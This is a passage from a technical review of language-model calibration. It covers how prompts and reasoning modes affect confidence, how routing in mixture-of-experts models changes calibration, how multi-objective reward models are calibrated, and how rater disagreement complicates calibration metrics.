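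Different confidence measures could explain why the first two studies found errors in opposite directions. Suppose 60% of a model's chains of reasoning on a question end in C and 40% end in B. Once a chain has concluded that the answer must be C, the probability of the letter C may be 0.99, because the preceding text makes any other letter unlikely. The letter probability used by Zhang and colleagues would then be 0.99, while the agreement measure used by Nakkiran and colleagues would be 0.6. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right even when only a modest majority of chains reached it, so agreement underestimated the model's accuracy.

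Nakkiran and colleagues argue that a base model is calibrated when it can predict, before writing anything, how likely it is to give each answer. It can do this for a short factual question, but often not for a long calculation. To test this, they trained small add-on modules on GSM8K to predict each Qwen2.5 base model's distribution of final answers from the question alone. Where the module predicted well, the model tended to be well calibrated.

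Qwen3's calibration improves in reasoning mode largely because its accuracy rises, as the earlier figures for Qwen3-32B suggested. In seven of the eight Qwen3 models that Tao and colleagues tested in both modes, the ECE of stated percentages fell by less than accuracy rose. For the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, accuracy rose from 52.9% to 76.6% and ECE fell from 0.370 to 0.165. Reasoning also seemed to improve ranking, since the AUROC of stated percentages rose in seven of the eight models.

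These studies also use "reasoning" to mean different things. Zhang and colleagues, like Nakkiran and colleagues, prompted models to write out steps, whereas Qwen3's reasoning mode comes from training for long chains of thought. Even Qwen3's ordinary mode wrote a short explanation in this test, so the Qwen3 result compares long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none.

### An experiment that would separate the factors

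None of these studies varies the weights, the examples, the format and the extraction method together. An experiment that did so would give the same questions to related models in every workable combination:

| Factor | Versions to test |
|---|---|
| Weights | Base; after supervised fine-tuning; after preference training |
| Solved examples | 0, 1, 4 and 8 |
| Format | Plain prompt; dialogue with turns labelled in ordinary words; chat template |
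| Confidence | Answer-letter probability; stated percentage; agreement among samples |

Switching the template on and off is an established method. *As a Language Model* (2026) used it to separate the effects of a model's weights from those of its format. The paper also cites earlier work in which the template changed how much models trusted retrieved documents.

Base models may fail when prompted with a chat template. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* reports that Qwen3-1.7B-Base produced gibberish on chat-formatted prompts because it could not interpret the template's special markers. A base model should be able to process the dialogue in ordinary words instead. Comparing that dialogue with the template in the post-trained models would show whether the markers affect calibration or only the conversational form does.

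The experiment should also use several wordings of each prompt. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2 Chat was more sensitive to paraphrases than its base model, so with only one wording, an effect of phrasing could be mistaken for an effect of post-training. The researchers would need thousands of questions and should score both the chosen answer and all the options from the same outputs. Reporting accuracy, the signed calibration gap and AUROC as well as ECE would show whether confidence itself had changed.

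For the comparison between zero-shot and few-shot prompts, the most useful number would be the difference between what examples do to an assistant and what they do to its base model:

(assistant's ECE with 8 examples − with 0) − (base model's ECE with 8 examples − with 0)

If eight examples lowered the base model's ECE from 0.20 to 0.10 but the assistant's only from 0.22 to 0.20, the difference between the two changes would be −0.02 − (−0.10) = 0.08. The examples would have reduced the assistant's ECE by 0.08 less than the base model's, and few-shot results from base models would be a poor guide to how the assistants people use respond to examples.

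## Calibration in mixture-of-experts models

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Each of its layers contains a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model replaces this network with a router and a set of experts. The output layer stays the same, so an MoE model still produces next-token probabilities in the usual way.

### How a router chooses experts

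Suppose a layer has N experts, E₁ to E_N, and uses K of them per token. The token reaches the router as a vector u. The router multiplies u by a learned matrix W to get a score, or router logit, for each expert, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities:

l = uW

p = softmax(l)

The router keeps the K experts with the highest probabilities. In the version that Li (2025), in *Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts*, describes, it then rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If S is the set of chosen experts, their weights and the layer's output are:

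gᵢ = pᵢ / Σⱼ∈S pⱼ

y = Σᵢ∈S gᵢ Eᵢ(u)

The other experts do no computation for this token, which is why an MoE model is cheap to run for its size.

Here is an invented layer with four experts and K = 2, in a model that chooses between answers A and B. For simplicity, each expert outputs one number, its contribution to the logit difference (A minus B).

| Expert | Router logit | Router probability | Weight | Expert's output |
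|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.609 | 0.731 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.224 | 0.269 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.136 | 0 | −5 |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.030 | 0 | 2 |

The layer's output is 0.731 × 3 − 0.269 × 1 = 1.92. If nothing else affects the two logits, the model's confidence in A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1.92)) = 0.87.

The router's weight of 0.731 is expert 1's share of the mixture, and only the 0.87 is a probability that the answer is A. If expert 2 had also output 3, the confidence would have been 0.95 with the same router weights. Researchers therefore measure the calibration of an MoE model's answers with the same metrics they use for a dense model.

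Routing can still change confidence, sometimes abruptly. If expert 3's router logit rose from 0.99 to 1.01, expert 3 would replace expert 2, and confidence in A would fall from 0.87 to 0.70. Such jumps are probably smaller in real models, because those models combine more experts and have many layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, combines eight experts in each of its 48 layers.

### What the router's own signals can show

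An MoE model also offers some measurements that a dense model doesn't have:

| Signal | How to compute it | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate entropy | −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ over the experts (1.01 in the example, where the maximum is ln 4 = 1.39) | Whether the router strongly prefers a few experts | Whether those experts lead to the right answer |
| Logit variance | Sum of the variances of the router logits, for a router that samples them | How uncertain the router's scores are | Whether another choice of experts would change the answer |
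| Stability under noise | Add noise to the token's vector and compare the experts chosen before and after | How easily the choice of experts changes | Whether the original choice was good |

Li and Wicker (2026), in *Variational Routing*, fine-tuned three MoE models on OpenBook QA and tested how well the first two signals separated OpenBook QA questions from questions in four other data sets. They measured this with AUROC, which here is the probability that a question from another data set gets a higher value than one from OpenBook QA. Depending on the model, the average AUROC over the four data sets was between 0.637 and 0.677 for gate entropy with a standard router, and between 0.733 and 0.773 for logit variance, which required a modified router.

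Most of the improvement was in medicine and law. On ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, logit variance did no better than gate entropy for IBM's Granite model (0.609 against 0.612). So logit variance seems to detect unfamiliar subject matter. This could be useful as a warning, but a model can still answer an unfamiliar question correctly or a familiar one incorrectly. Li and Wicker don't report how well any router signal separates right answers from wrong ones, so these results don't show that the signals could serve as confidence values.

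They attribute the success of logit variance partly to correlations between experts. But a sum of variances leaves out covariances, so it doesn't directly measure those correlations. A version of the router that treated the experts as independent did almost as well, with scores from 0.723 to 0.756.

Li and Wicker measured stability by dividing the number of experts chosen both times by the number chosen at least once. If 7 of 8 experts stay the same, the score is 7/9, or 0.78. For Granite's standard router, the average score fell from 0.946 at the lowest noise level to 0.422 at the highest.

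They conclude that standard routing is brittle, but their highest noise level is large enough that many changes in expert choice aren't surprising. At that level, the noise in each dimension has a standard deviation of 0.01 times the average length of a token's vector. Granite's vectors have 1,536 dimensions, so the whole noise vector is about 0.01 × √1536 = 0.39 times as long as a typical token's vector.

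### A router that samples its scores

Li and Wicker argue that routers of the standard kind make models overconfident, and they replace each fixed router logit with a probability distribution. A small added network reads the token's vector and outputs a correction Δ to the logits and a matrix L, which determines how much the logits vary and how they vary together. One sample of the logits is

l = uW + Δ + Lε

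where ε is a vector of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. When the model answers a question, the router draws 35 samples, applies softmax to each, averages the resulting probabilities and then picks the top K experts. The experts run only once, so the method adds only about 1% to the computation.

Averaging after the softmax can change which experts the router picks. In the example above, suppose expert 3's logit is 2.0 in one sample and −1.0 in another, which still averages 0.5, while the other logits stay fixed. Expert 3's probability is then 0.41 in the first sample and 0.03 in the second, an average of 0.22. Expert 2's probability averages only 0.20, so the router picks expert 3 instead.

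Li and Wicker train the added network to lower the model's usual loss plus a penalty, which they multiply by a small constant:

penalty = ½ (‖Δ‖² + tr Σ − ln |Σ| − N), where Σ = LLᵀ

The penalty is zero when there is no correction and every logit varies independently with a variance of 1. The penalty keeps the logits near their original values and prevents their variance from shrinking to zero. Fitting a distribution while penalizing its distance from a reference distribution is called variational inference.

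They first fine-tuned each model on 5,000 questions. They then froze it and trained only the added networks, which they placed in the ten layers where expert choice was least stable. The test had 500 questions, with a zero-shot prompt that asked for just the letter of the answer. These are the results on OpenBook QA:

| Router | ECE: Granite / Qwen1.5-MoE / DeepSeek-MoE | Accuracy, %: Granite / Qwen1.5-MoE / DeepSeek-MoE |
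|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.252 / 0.127 / 0.168 | 74.6 / 80.4 / 80.2 |
| Expert sampling at one fixed temperature | 0.107 / 0.102 / 0.146 | 71.6 / 81.7 / 80.8 |
| Random dropout in the router | 0.037 / 0.064 / 0.103 | 73.4 / 79.8 / 79.4 |
| Variational | 0.015 / 0.014 / 0.054 | 74.0 / 80.2 / 80.0 |

The variational router cut ECE by far more than chance could explain and hardly changed accuracy. The differences between the lowest ECE values mean less, because even a perfectly calibrated model with 500 answers spread evenly over five bins would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance.

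On MedMCQA, a set of medical questions, calibration improved but accuracy fell from 55.0% to 49.4% for Granite and from 54.2% to 49.0% for Qwen.

### Was the standard router to blame?

These results show that changing the router can improve calibration, but they don't establish that the standard router caused the original error, because Li and Wicker did not fine-tune a dense model the same way. If Granite's ECE of 0.252 came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was 0.998. Repeated training on 5,000 questions might make a dense model just as overconfident.

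An earlier result also suggests that models with standard routing can be well calibrated. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 MoE model, whose base version had an ECE of only 0.040 on MMLU.

Ordinary temperature scaling would have been another useful comparison. The fixed temperature in the table applies to the router's logits, so it can change which experts run and which answer the model gives. A temperature applied to the final answer probabilities would change neither, and might also remove much of the error. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether correcting confidence at the router works better than correcting it at the output.

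Some evidence suggests that calibration depends on which layers are changed. When Li and Wicker put the variational router in Granite's first ten layers, ECE fell only from 0.252 to 0.242. Putting it in the last ten layers lowered ECE to 0.104, and putting it in the ten least stable layers lowered it to 0.015. Extra training alone therefore doesn't explain the improvement. They also tried random expert selection in the pretrained Granite model, without fine-tuning it on a task. Using it in a single middle or late layer often lowered ECE without reducing accuracy.

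Two problems in the full results are reasons to be cautious about the exact figures. On SciQ, a set of science questions, Qwen with its standard router had an accuracy of 87.2% and an ECE of 0.274. Overconfidence can account for at most 0.128 of that ECE, because only 12.8% of the answers were wrong, so the model must have been underconfident on balance. This contradicts the claim that standard routers make models overconfident. The same table gives a maximum calibration error of 1.462 for DeepSeek on MedMCQA, which is impossible because confidence and accuracy can't differ by more than 1.

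### Routing on uncertain tokens

Some routing decisions are likely to be poor. During training, only the chosen experts contribute to the output, so the loss doesn't measure whether other experts would have done better on a given token. Developers usually add a load-balancing term to keep the router from overusing a few experts, but that term depends on how often the router uses each expert overall, not on which experts suit a particular token.

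Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, tested the choices directly. They took correct solutions that Qwen3-30B-A3B had written to hard mathematics problems. At each token, they replaced the chosen experts in one layer with another set of the same size and ran the rest of the model as usual. They tried 32 alternative sets per token and recorded the probability that each gave to the token that actually came next in the solution. They then grouped the tokens by the average probability under the alternatives. These are the results for the last layer:

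| Average probability under the alternatives | Share of tokens | Standard choice was the best | Probability: standard choice | Probability: best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 78.7% | 51.9% | 0.996 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 14.3% | 1.5% | 0.779 | 0.889 |
| 0.5 or below | 6.9% | 0.8% | 0.402 | 0.606 |

Almost any reasonable set of experts works on the easiest tokens, so an unstable choice there may do no harm, but on the most uncertain tokens the standard choice is almost never the best of the 33. The pattern also held for three other MoE models, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, with gaps of 12 to 25 percentage points on the most uncertain tokens.

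The 20-point gap exaggerates how badly the router does because it compares one choice with the best of many, picked after the result is known. The best of 32 random draws from a bell curve lies, on average, about two standard deviations above the mean. If the sets of experts gave probabilities that varied around 0.40 with a standard deviation of 0.10, the best would be close to 0.60 even if the router could not predict which set that would be. The standard choice also ranked among the top ten of the 33 for 36.7% of the most uncertain tokens, compared with 30% expected by chance. This suggests that the router chooses little better than at random on these tokens, rather than consistently badly.

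Yoon and colleagues retrained only the last layer's router to prefer the better sets of experts. For two models, this slightly raised the share of competition problems solved at least once in several attempts, so some poor routing choices can be corrected without changing any expert. But on the original solutions, the average probability of the correct next token over all tokens stayed at about 0.90, so the retraining recovered little of the gap.

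None of this measures calibration, because Yoon and colleagues used only correct solutions, where a higher probability for the next token always counts as an improvement. If a change in routing raised the probability of tokens in wrong solutions just as much, the model could become more overconfident. A calibration test would have to include both correct and wrong solutions and compare the model's confidence in its final answers with how often they are right.

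### One comparison with dense models

Tao and colleagues compared Qwen3-30B-A3B with Qwen3-32B, a dense model of similar total size and closely matched training. They report that the MoE model was better calibrated both with and without reasoning when they measured confidence from hedging words. Their appendix supports this only for the reasoning mode. The table adds two other dense models from the same family, chosen because their accuracy is close to that of one of the models in the comparison:

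| Mode and model | Accuracy | ECE: token / stated / hedging | AUROC: token / stated / hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, Qwen3-14B (dense) | 0.632 | 0.292 / 0.266 / 0.247 | 0.700 / 0.704 / 0.723 |
| Ordinary, Qwen3-32B (dense) | 0.697 | 0.149 / 0.228 / 0.218 | 0.688 / 0.689 / 0.705 |
| Ordinary, Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 0.662 | 0.269 / 0.264 / 0.243 | 0.733 / 0.733 / 0.748 |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-8B (dense) | 0.840 | 0.072 / 0.073 / 0.068 | 0.785 / 0.764 / 0.765 |
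| Reasoning, Qwen3-32B (dense) | 0.841 | 0.042 / 0.099 / 0.092 | 0.791 / 0.733 / 0.726 |
| Reasoning, Qwen3-30B-A3B (MoE) | 0.861 | 0.080 / 0.068 / 0.052 | 0.791 / 0.794 / 0.788 |

In ordinary mode, the MoE model had a higher ECE than Qwen3-32B with all three confidence measures. The difference was 0.036 for stated percentages and 0.025 for hedging, close to or below the 0.035 difference in accuracy. The MoE model's ECE was almost the same as that of the slightly less accurate Qwen3-14B, so the MoE design made little visible difference to calibration.

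With reasoning, the MoE model was better calibrated than Qwen3-32B on stated percentages and hedging but worse on token probabilities. Its lead on hedging depends partly on the comparison model. Qwen3-8B was as accurate as Qwen3-32B and had a clearly lower ECE on hedging (0.068 versus 0.092). The MoE model's lead on hedging is therefore 0.016 over Qwen3-8B, compared with 0.040 over Qwen3-32B, and the MoE model is also 2 points more accurate than Qwen3-8B.

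The MoE model's advantage in ranking is more consistent. In ordinary mode, it had a higher AUROC than both dense models in the table for every confidence measure. But when Tao and colleagues measured agreement with ten further samples in ordinary mode, Qwen3-32B did better on both AUROC (0.817 against 0.789) and ECE (0.082 against 0.155).

It is also debatable which dense model makes a fair comparison. Qwen3-32B matches the MoE model's total parameters but uses about ten times as many per token. Qwen3-4B is closer in parameters used per token, but it is much less accurate, which affects ECE. Tao and colleagues note that few comparable pairs exist and call for more systematic tests.

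### Adding examples to an MoE model's prompt

Zhang and colleagues describe Mistral-7B as a sparse mixture of experts, but it is a dense model. The MoE model from the same company is called Mixtral. They report that Mistral-7B's accuracy and calibration were similar to those of LLaMA-2-7B, and conclude that their findings also hold for a different architecture. Their result extends the findings to another dense model, but it is not evidence about how MoE models respond to examples in the prompt.

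Li and Wicker used only zero-shot prompts, and Tao and colleagues did not vary the number of solved examples. None of the studies discussed here varies that number for both an MoE model and a matched dense one, so they do not show whether the changes in calibration that examples caused in LLaMA also occur in MoE models of similar ability.

Examples could also affect an MoE model by changing the vectors that reach the router, which can change which experts process the token that determines the answer. A researcher could measure this effect with Yoon and colleagues' method by running a few-shot prompt twice, once normally and once with the experts that the model chose for that token under the zero-shot prompt. The difference in confidence between the two runs would show how much of the examples' effect comes from the change of experts at that token.

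## Calibration of reward models with several objectives

A reward model scores responses, and developers use these scores in post-training to steer an assistant towards responses that people prefer. The scores also imply probabilities, so researchers can measure a reward model's calibration much as they would a classifier's. However, the outcome is which of two responses a rater chooses, rather than whether an answer is correct.

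### From two scores to a probability

Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which dates from 1952. If responses A and B to the same prompt have scores r(A) and r(B), then

P(a rater prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

A response with a reward lead of 0 has a 50% predicted chance of being preferred, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training minimises the log loss on people's choices, −ln σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), over many judged pairs.

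A reward model's predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes none of them. A single score is therefore not the probability that a response is correct. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* notes that a system that needs this probability, for example for a safety check, has to add a separate calibration step.

Multiplying the scores changes the predictions. If every score doubles, a lead of 1 becomes 2 and the predicted preference rises from 73% to 88%, although the model still picks the same response in every pair. Training choices can have a similar effect. In *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals*, Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on the same pairs with either hard labels or softer target probabilities. With the standard Bradley-Terry loss, soft targets made the average score difference 10% to 18% smaller, depending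 on how they assigned the targets to pairs. Accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### Measuring ECE against held-out choices

A researcher computes ECE on pairs the reward model did not see in training, using the model's predicted probability as the confidence and the rater's choice as the outcome. Preference data sets usually list the preferred response first, so if the researcher always computed the probability of the first response, the outcome would be 1 every time.

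*RewardUQ* (2026) avoids this problem by including each pair in both orders, with opposite outcomes. A researcher can also keep one order and score only the response the model ranks higher, so that confidence runs from 0.5 to 1. With ten equal-width bins, both versions give the same ECE, because using both orders repeats each gap in the mirror-image bin. The signed calibration gap works only with the single order, because with both orders average confidence and average outcome are always 0.5, so the gap is always zero.

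*RewardUQ* compares ways of adding uncertainty estimates to reward models. On RewardBench, a set of response pairs for testing reward models, those built on Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters had ECEs below 0.1. The smaller models put most predictions near 0.5 and were slightly overconfident in the rest. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an ECE of 0.052 on RewardBench for its best model and 0.267 for its baseline. But it sorted scores into bad, normal and good tiers and checked them against quality labels, so these figures don't measure calibration on pairwise choices.

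A reward model's calibration also depends on whose choices it predicts and on which pairs. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) defines calibration relative to a target population of people and a reference distribution of comparisons, and states that calibration may fail when the comparisons come from another distribution. A model that is calibrated on randomly chosen pairs could be overconfident on pairs chosen for their difficulty.

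### One score per objective

Multi-objective alignment trains an assistant towards several goals that can conflict. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Orchestrator*, describe the usual method, which trains one reward model per objective and adds up the scores:

r(x, y) = w₁r₁(x, y) + w₂r₂(x, y) + … + w_K r_K(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and the weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences* that a single score tends to learn the preference of an average user, which is one reason to keep the scores separate. If two users prefer a detailed response and a third prefers a short one, a single score favours the detailed response for everyone. Wang and colleagues instead let each user set the weights, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and −0.6 for verbosity.

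A weighted sum is sensitive to the scale of each score. Suppose response A leads response B by 4 on helpfulness and trails by 1 on harmlessness. With equal weights, A wins. If the harmlessness model's scores were five times as large, A would trail by 5 on harmlessness and lose, even though that model would still rank every pair the same way. *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for image generators, where reward models for different qualities had different ranges. It replaces each raw score with the image's average predicted win rate against other images for the same prompt, which always lies between 0 and 1.

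*ORPG* (2026), a method for training on helpfulness and safety together, rescales both scores using statistics from a held-out set. The paper calls this step calibration, but rescaling alone does not test whether predictions match people's choices.

The arbitrary zero point of each objective's scores can matter too. Liu and colleagues train a small network to choose weights for each prompt, using a softmax across the objectives' scores for a preferred response as the training targets. If helpfulness and harmlessness have equal scores and the softmax temperature is 1, each gets a target weight of 0.5. Adding 2 to every helpfulness score would leave all helpfulness predictions unchanged but raise the helpfulness weight to 0.88. Unless the scores are centred first, each weight depends partly on arbitrary offsets from training.

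Calibrating each reward model separately would put their scores on a common scale, since a lead of 1 would then always mean that 73% of raters prefer the higher-scoring response. But the size of the lead still wouldn't show how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone might agree that one response is very slightly safer, which would give it a large lead for a trivial difference in safety.

### Calibrated parts, miscalibrated whole

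Even two perfectly calibrated reward models can give a badly calibrated total. In the example above, A leads by 4 on helpfulness, so 98% of raters prefer it on that criterion, but it trails by 1 on harmlessness, so only 27% prefer it there. With equal weights, A's combined lead is 0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, so the combined model predicts that 82% of raters will choose A.

Suppose that half the raters judge only helpfulness and the other half only harmlessness. The share who choose A is then 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 27% = 63%. The combined model predicts 82%, so it is overconfident by 19 percentage points on this pair, although each of its parts correctly predicts the raters who judge by its objective.

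Changing the size of the weights doesn't solve the problem. Weights of 0.17 each would fit this pair and its mirror image, but not a pair on which the two criteria agree:

| A's lead: helpfulness / harmlessness | Raters who choose A | Predicted, weights 0.5 | Predicted, weights 0.17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 / −1 | 63% | 82% | 63% |
| 1 / −4 | 37% | 18% | 37% |
| 4 / 4 | 98% | 98% | 80% |

No pair of weights fits all three rows, because a weighted sum describes a rater who balances both criteria, and these rows come from a mixture of raters who each use one. Averaging the two predicted probabilities would fit every row here, but it would be wrong if each rater balanced both criteria. Determining which combination is calibrated requires held-out overall choices.

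*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for rankings, that calibration on smaller sets of items does not guarantee calibration on the full ranking. Suppose half the raters rank three responses A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair is split evenly, so a model that gives all six orders the same probability is right about each pair. But it predicts that a third of raters will put B first, when none do. B could be a compromise response that neither group likes best.

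Thies and colleagues also tested reward models and found that calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with benchmark accuracy. They cite work by Halpern and colleagues, who trained several reward functions together so that the functions' combined prediction matches the split among annotators. This method suits a divided population better than a single weighted score does.

### Diversified preferences and calibration error

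*On Diversified Preferences of Large Language Model Alignment* is an early study by Zeng, Dai and colleagues (2023) of reward-model calibration across different kinds of preference. They trained reward models on five human preference datasets, separately and combined, starting from Pythia and LLaMA2 models with 1.4 to 13 billion parameters. The datasets were Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless sets, OASST1 (assistant conversations), WebGPT (answers based on web searches) and Summarize (summaries).

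They also proposed a training method called MORE. For each batch, it calculates the direction in which each data set would push the reward model's last layer, then picks the weights that make the combined push as small as possible. The aim is to learn what the data sets share and limit what is peculiar to one of them. These are the results for LLaMA2-7B:

| Reward model | Average accuracy | Average ECE | ECE, Helpful | ECE, Harmless |
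|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate model for each set | 69.3% | 0.033 | 0.008 | 0.023 |
| Average of the separate models' scores | 58.2% | 0.039 | not given | not given |
| One model, mixed data | 70.1% | 0.057 | 0.018 | 0.039 |
| One model, MORE | 70.3% | 0.046 | 0.008 | 0.021 |

Mixing the data raised average ECE from 0.033 to 0.057 even though accuracy rose slightly. Averaging the five separate models' raw scores lowered accuracy by 11 points but gave a lower ECE than mixing the data. Zeng and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to conflicts between preferences, and differences in scale may also have contributed.

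ECE is rarely measured separately for two objectives, as it is in the last two columns. None of the 2026 studies discussed here reports it separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. *RewardUQ*, for example, models a single overall preference.

Unfortunately, these figures don't fit other numbers in the same paper. Zeng and colleagues also list the unusually large score differences, or outliers. For the MORE model on Helpful, outliers average 0.81 on pairs it ranked correctly and 0.55 on pairs it ranked wrongly. All other differences should be smaller than the outliers, so with an accuracy of 71.9%, average confidence can be at most

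0.719 × σ(0.81) + 0.281 × σ(0.55) = 0.68

Average confidence is therefore at least 0.04 below accuracy, so ECE must also be at least 0.04, but the reported value is 0.008. The two tables may use differently scaled scores, or the ECE calculation may differ from the formula in the paper. If the score differences are right, this model was underconfident on Helpful, and MORE's tendency to shrink these differences may not have improved calibration.

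### Does better calibration produce a better assistant?

Zeng and colleagues report that reward models with lower ECE led to better-aligned assistants. They sampled four responses per prompt from Alpaca-7B, fine-tuned it on the response that the reward model scored highest, and had GPT-4 compare the resulting assistants. With LLaMA2-7B as the reward model, the assistant trained with MORE won 45% of comparisons against the one trained with mixed data, lost 32% and tied 23%. The two reward models had almost the same accuracy on Helpful and Harmless, but average ECE on those sets was 0.014 for MORE and 0.028 for mixed data. The Pythia models gave similar win rates.

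This doesn't show that calibration caused the improvement. Choosing the best of four responses depends only on how the reward model ranks them. Halving every score could change ECE a great deal, but the same response would be chosen each time, so the resulting assistant would be the same. MORE must have changed how the reward model ranked some responses, and its lower ECE may be a side effect of that change.

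Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better, improved on the Helpful objective from 16.9 to 12.0 but worsened on Harmless from 8.7 to 10.0. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only this alignment method. A method such as PPO, which uses the size of the reward, might depend more directly on calibration.

### CHARM and Chatbot Arena

Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CHARM*, correct a bias towards the responses of particular language models. Their reference is Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare responses from two anonymous models. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, which imply an expected win rate for model O over model R:

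P(O) = 1 / (1 + 10^((Elo_R − Elo_O)/400))

Like Bradley-Terry, this is a logistic function of a difference. Zhu and colleagues compare P(O) with the reward model's average predicted win rate for O over many prompts. They divide the absolute gap by the larger of P(O) and 1 − P(O) and call the result the mismatch degree. If people prefer O 40% of the time and the reward model predicts 90%, the mismatch degree is 0.50 / 0.60 = 0.83.

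CHARM then finds one number to add to all of O's scores so that the two win rates agree. If O led by 2.2 on every prompt, which gives a 90% win rate, the correction would be −2.6. The researchers use the corrected scores to relabel which response in each pair is preferred, then train the reward model further on the new labels.

They did this with 20,000 prompts, using GPT-4o-mini as the reference model and a version of Gemma-2-9B, which the reward models overrated, as model O. These are results for the reward models with the highest and lowest mismatch, measured as accuracy on RM-Bench, a test with subtle differences between responses:

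| Reward model | Mismatch degree | Original | Trained on uncorrected labels | Trained with CHARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3% | 65.8% | 66.0% |

Across five reward models, CHARM raised average accuracy by 0.74 points. In tests with different pairs of language models, larger mismatches were associated with larger gains (correlation 0.747). Zhu and colleagues also used the original and corrected Skywork models to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO. On one measure of instruction following, its score rose from 72.1% before training to 72.3% with the original version and 74.5% with the corrected one.

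The gains are modest but useful. They don't show that the reward model is calibrated in the sense of ECE, because CHARM matches one average win rate, not the predictions on individual pairs. With Skywork, the mismatch ranged from 0.32 on mathematics and reasoning to 0.89 on factual questions, so a single offset corrects too much in some categories and too little in others. Using a separate offset for each category raised RM-Bench accuracy by another 0.9 points.

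The correction can also overshoot. Emojis were 2.38 times as common in preferred responses as in rejected ones before the correction, and 0.61 times as common after it. Arena votes record an overall preference, so they can't show whether a reward model overrates a response's helpfulness or its safety.

### A calibrated reward model is not a calibrated assistant

A calibrated reward model predicts how often raters will choose a response, while a calibrated assistant's confidence matches how often its answers are right or acceptable. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a polished wrong answer to a plain correct one. A reward model that predicts 70% is calibrated, but an assistant that gives the polished answer with a confidence of 0.7 is badly overconfident if such answers are always wrong. Raters may also strongly prefer one response when both are wrong or harmful.

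Training an assistant on a calibrated reward model doesn't make the assistant calibrated. Under the standard formula behind DPO, described earlier, a score lead of r multiplies a response's odds over another by exp(r/β). If two responses start out equally likely and the one that 73% of raters prefer leads by 1, the assistant ends up giving that response rather than the other 73% of the time with β = 1, 88% with β = 0.5, and over 99.9% with β = 0.1. The assistant's probabilities therefore depend on the developer's choice of β even when the reward model is perfectly calibrated, and none of them need match how often the response is correct. Reward models that favour confidently worded answers can also distort the assistant's stated confidence.

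## Why calibrated behaviour under several objectives is hard to validate

Developers often describe the aim of post-training as an assistant that is helpful, harmless and honest. If such an assistant were calibrated, 90% of the responses to which it gives a 90% chance of meeting all three objectives would meet them:

P(helpful, harmless and honest | confidence = p) = p

To test this, a researcher needs a yes-or-no outcome on each objective for every response, which existing evaluations don't always supply. *We Think, Therefore We Align LLMs to Helpful, Harmless and Honest* (2025) measures helpfulness as a win rate, using GPT-4o to compare responses. An unhelpful response can still beat a worse one, so the formula needs an absolute standard, such as a written rubric with a pass mark.

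Honesty is harder to define for a single response. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) recounts that the OpenAI researchers who built InstructGPT, an early assistant, doubted they could measure honesty without access to the model's beliefs, so they measured whether its statements were true. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) treats honesty as confidence that matches the chance of a correct answer. Because only a large set of answers can have that property, raters who judge one response at a time cannot assess it, but they can use truthfulness as a substitute.

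The researcher also has to decide when the model gives its confidence. Confidence given before the response applies to every response the model might write, while confidence given afterwards applies only to the one it wrote.

### When raters disagree

Suppose 60 of 100 raters judge a response harmless, so a majority vote labels it harmless. A model that predicted the split exactly would have a confidence of 0.60 in that label. On responses like this one, its prediction would match the majority label every time, so it would look underconfident by 40 percentage points.

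*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) demonstrates this problem on ChaosNLI, a textual inference data set with 100 votes per item. An artificial classifier that output the true vote shares had an accuracy of 1.00 but an ECE of 0.25. RoBERTa, a language model fine-tuned for the task, had an ECE of 0.14, which temperature scaling cut to 0.03. By the usual metric, the classifier that matched the raters perfectly was the worst calibrated of the three. The items in ChaosNLI were chosen because at most three of five earlier raters had agreed on them, so the distortion would be smaller on less contested data.

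Baan and colleagues propose comparing the model's probabilities f with the vote shares π on each item:

distance = ½ × Σᵧ |f(y) − π(y)|

If 60% of raters call a response harmless and the model's confidence is 0.90, the distance between the two is 0.30. Temperature scaling hardly helped RoBERTa on this measure. It reduced the average distance from 0.26 to 0.22, but the model's confidence matched the votes almost perfectly on fewer items than before.

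Predicting votes changes what calibration means. A confidence of 0.9 becomes a prediction that 90% of raters will approve, which is different from a 90% chance that the response is acceptable to everyone. Here are two invented sets of 100 responses, with a model that always has a confidence of 0.9:

| Invented set | Approval by raters | Gap for a randomly chosen rater | Average distance from the votes |
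|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cases | Everyone approves of 90 responses, and no one approves of 10 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Contested cases | 90% of raters approve of each response | 0 | 0 |

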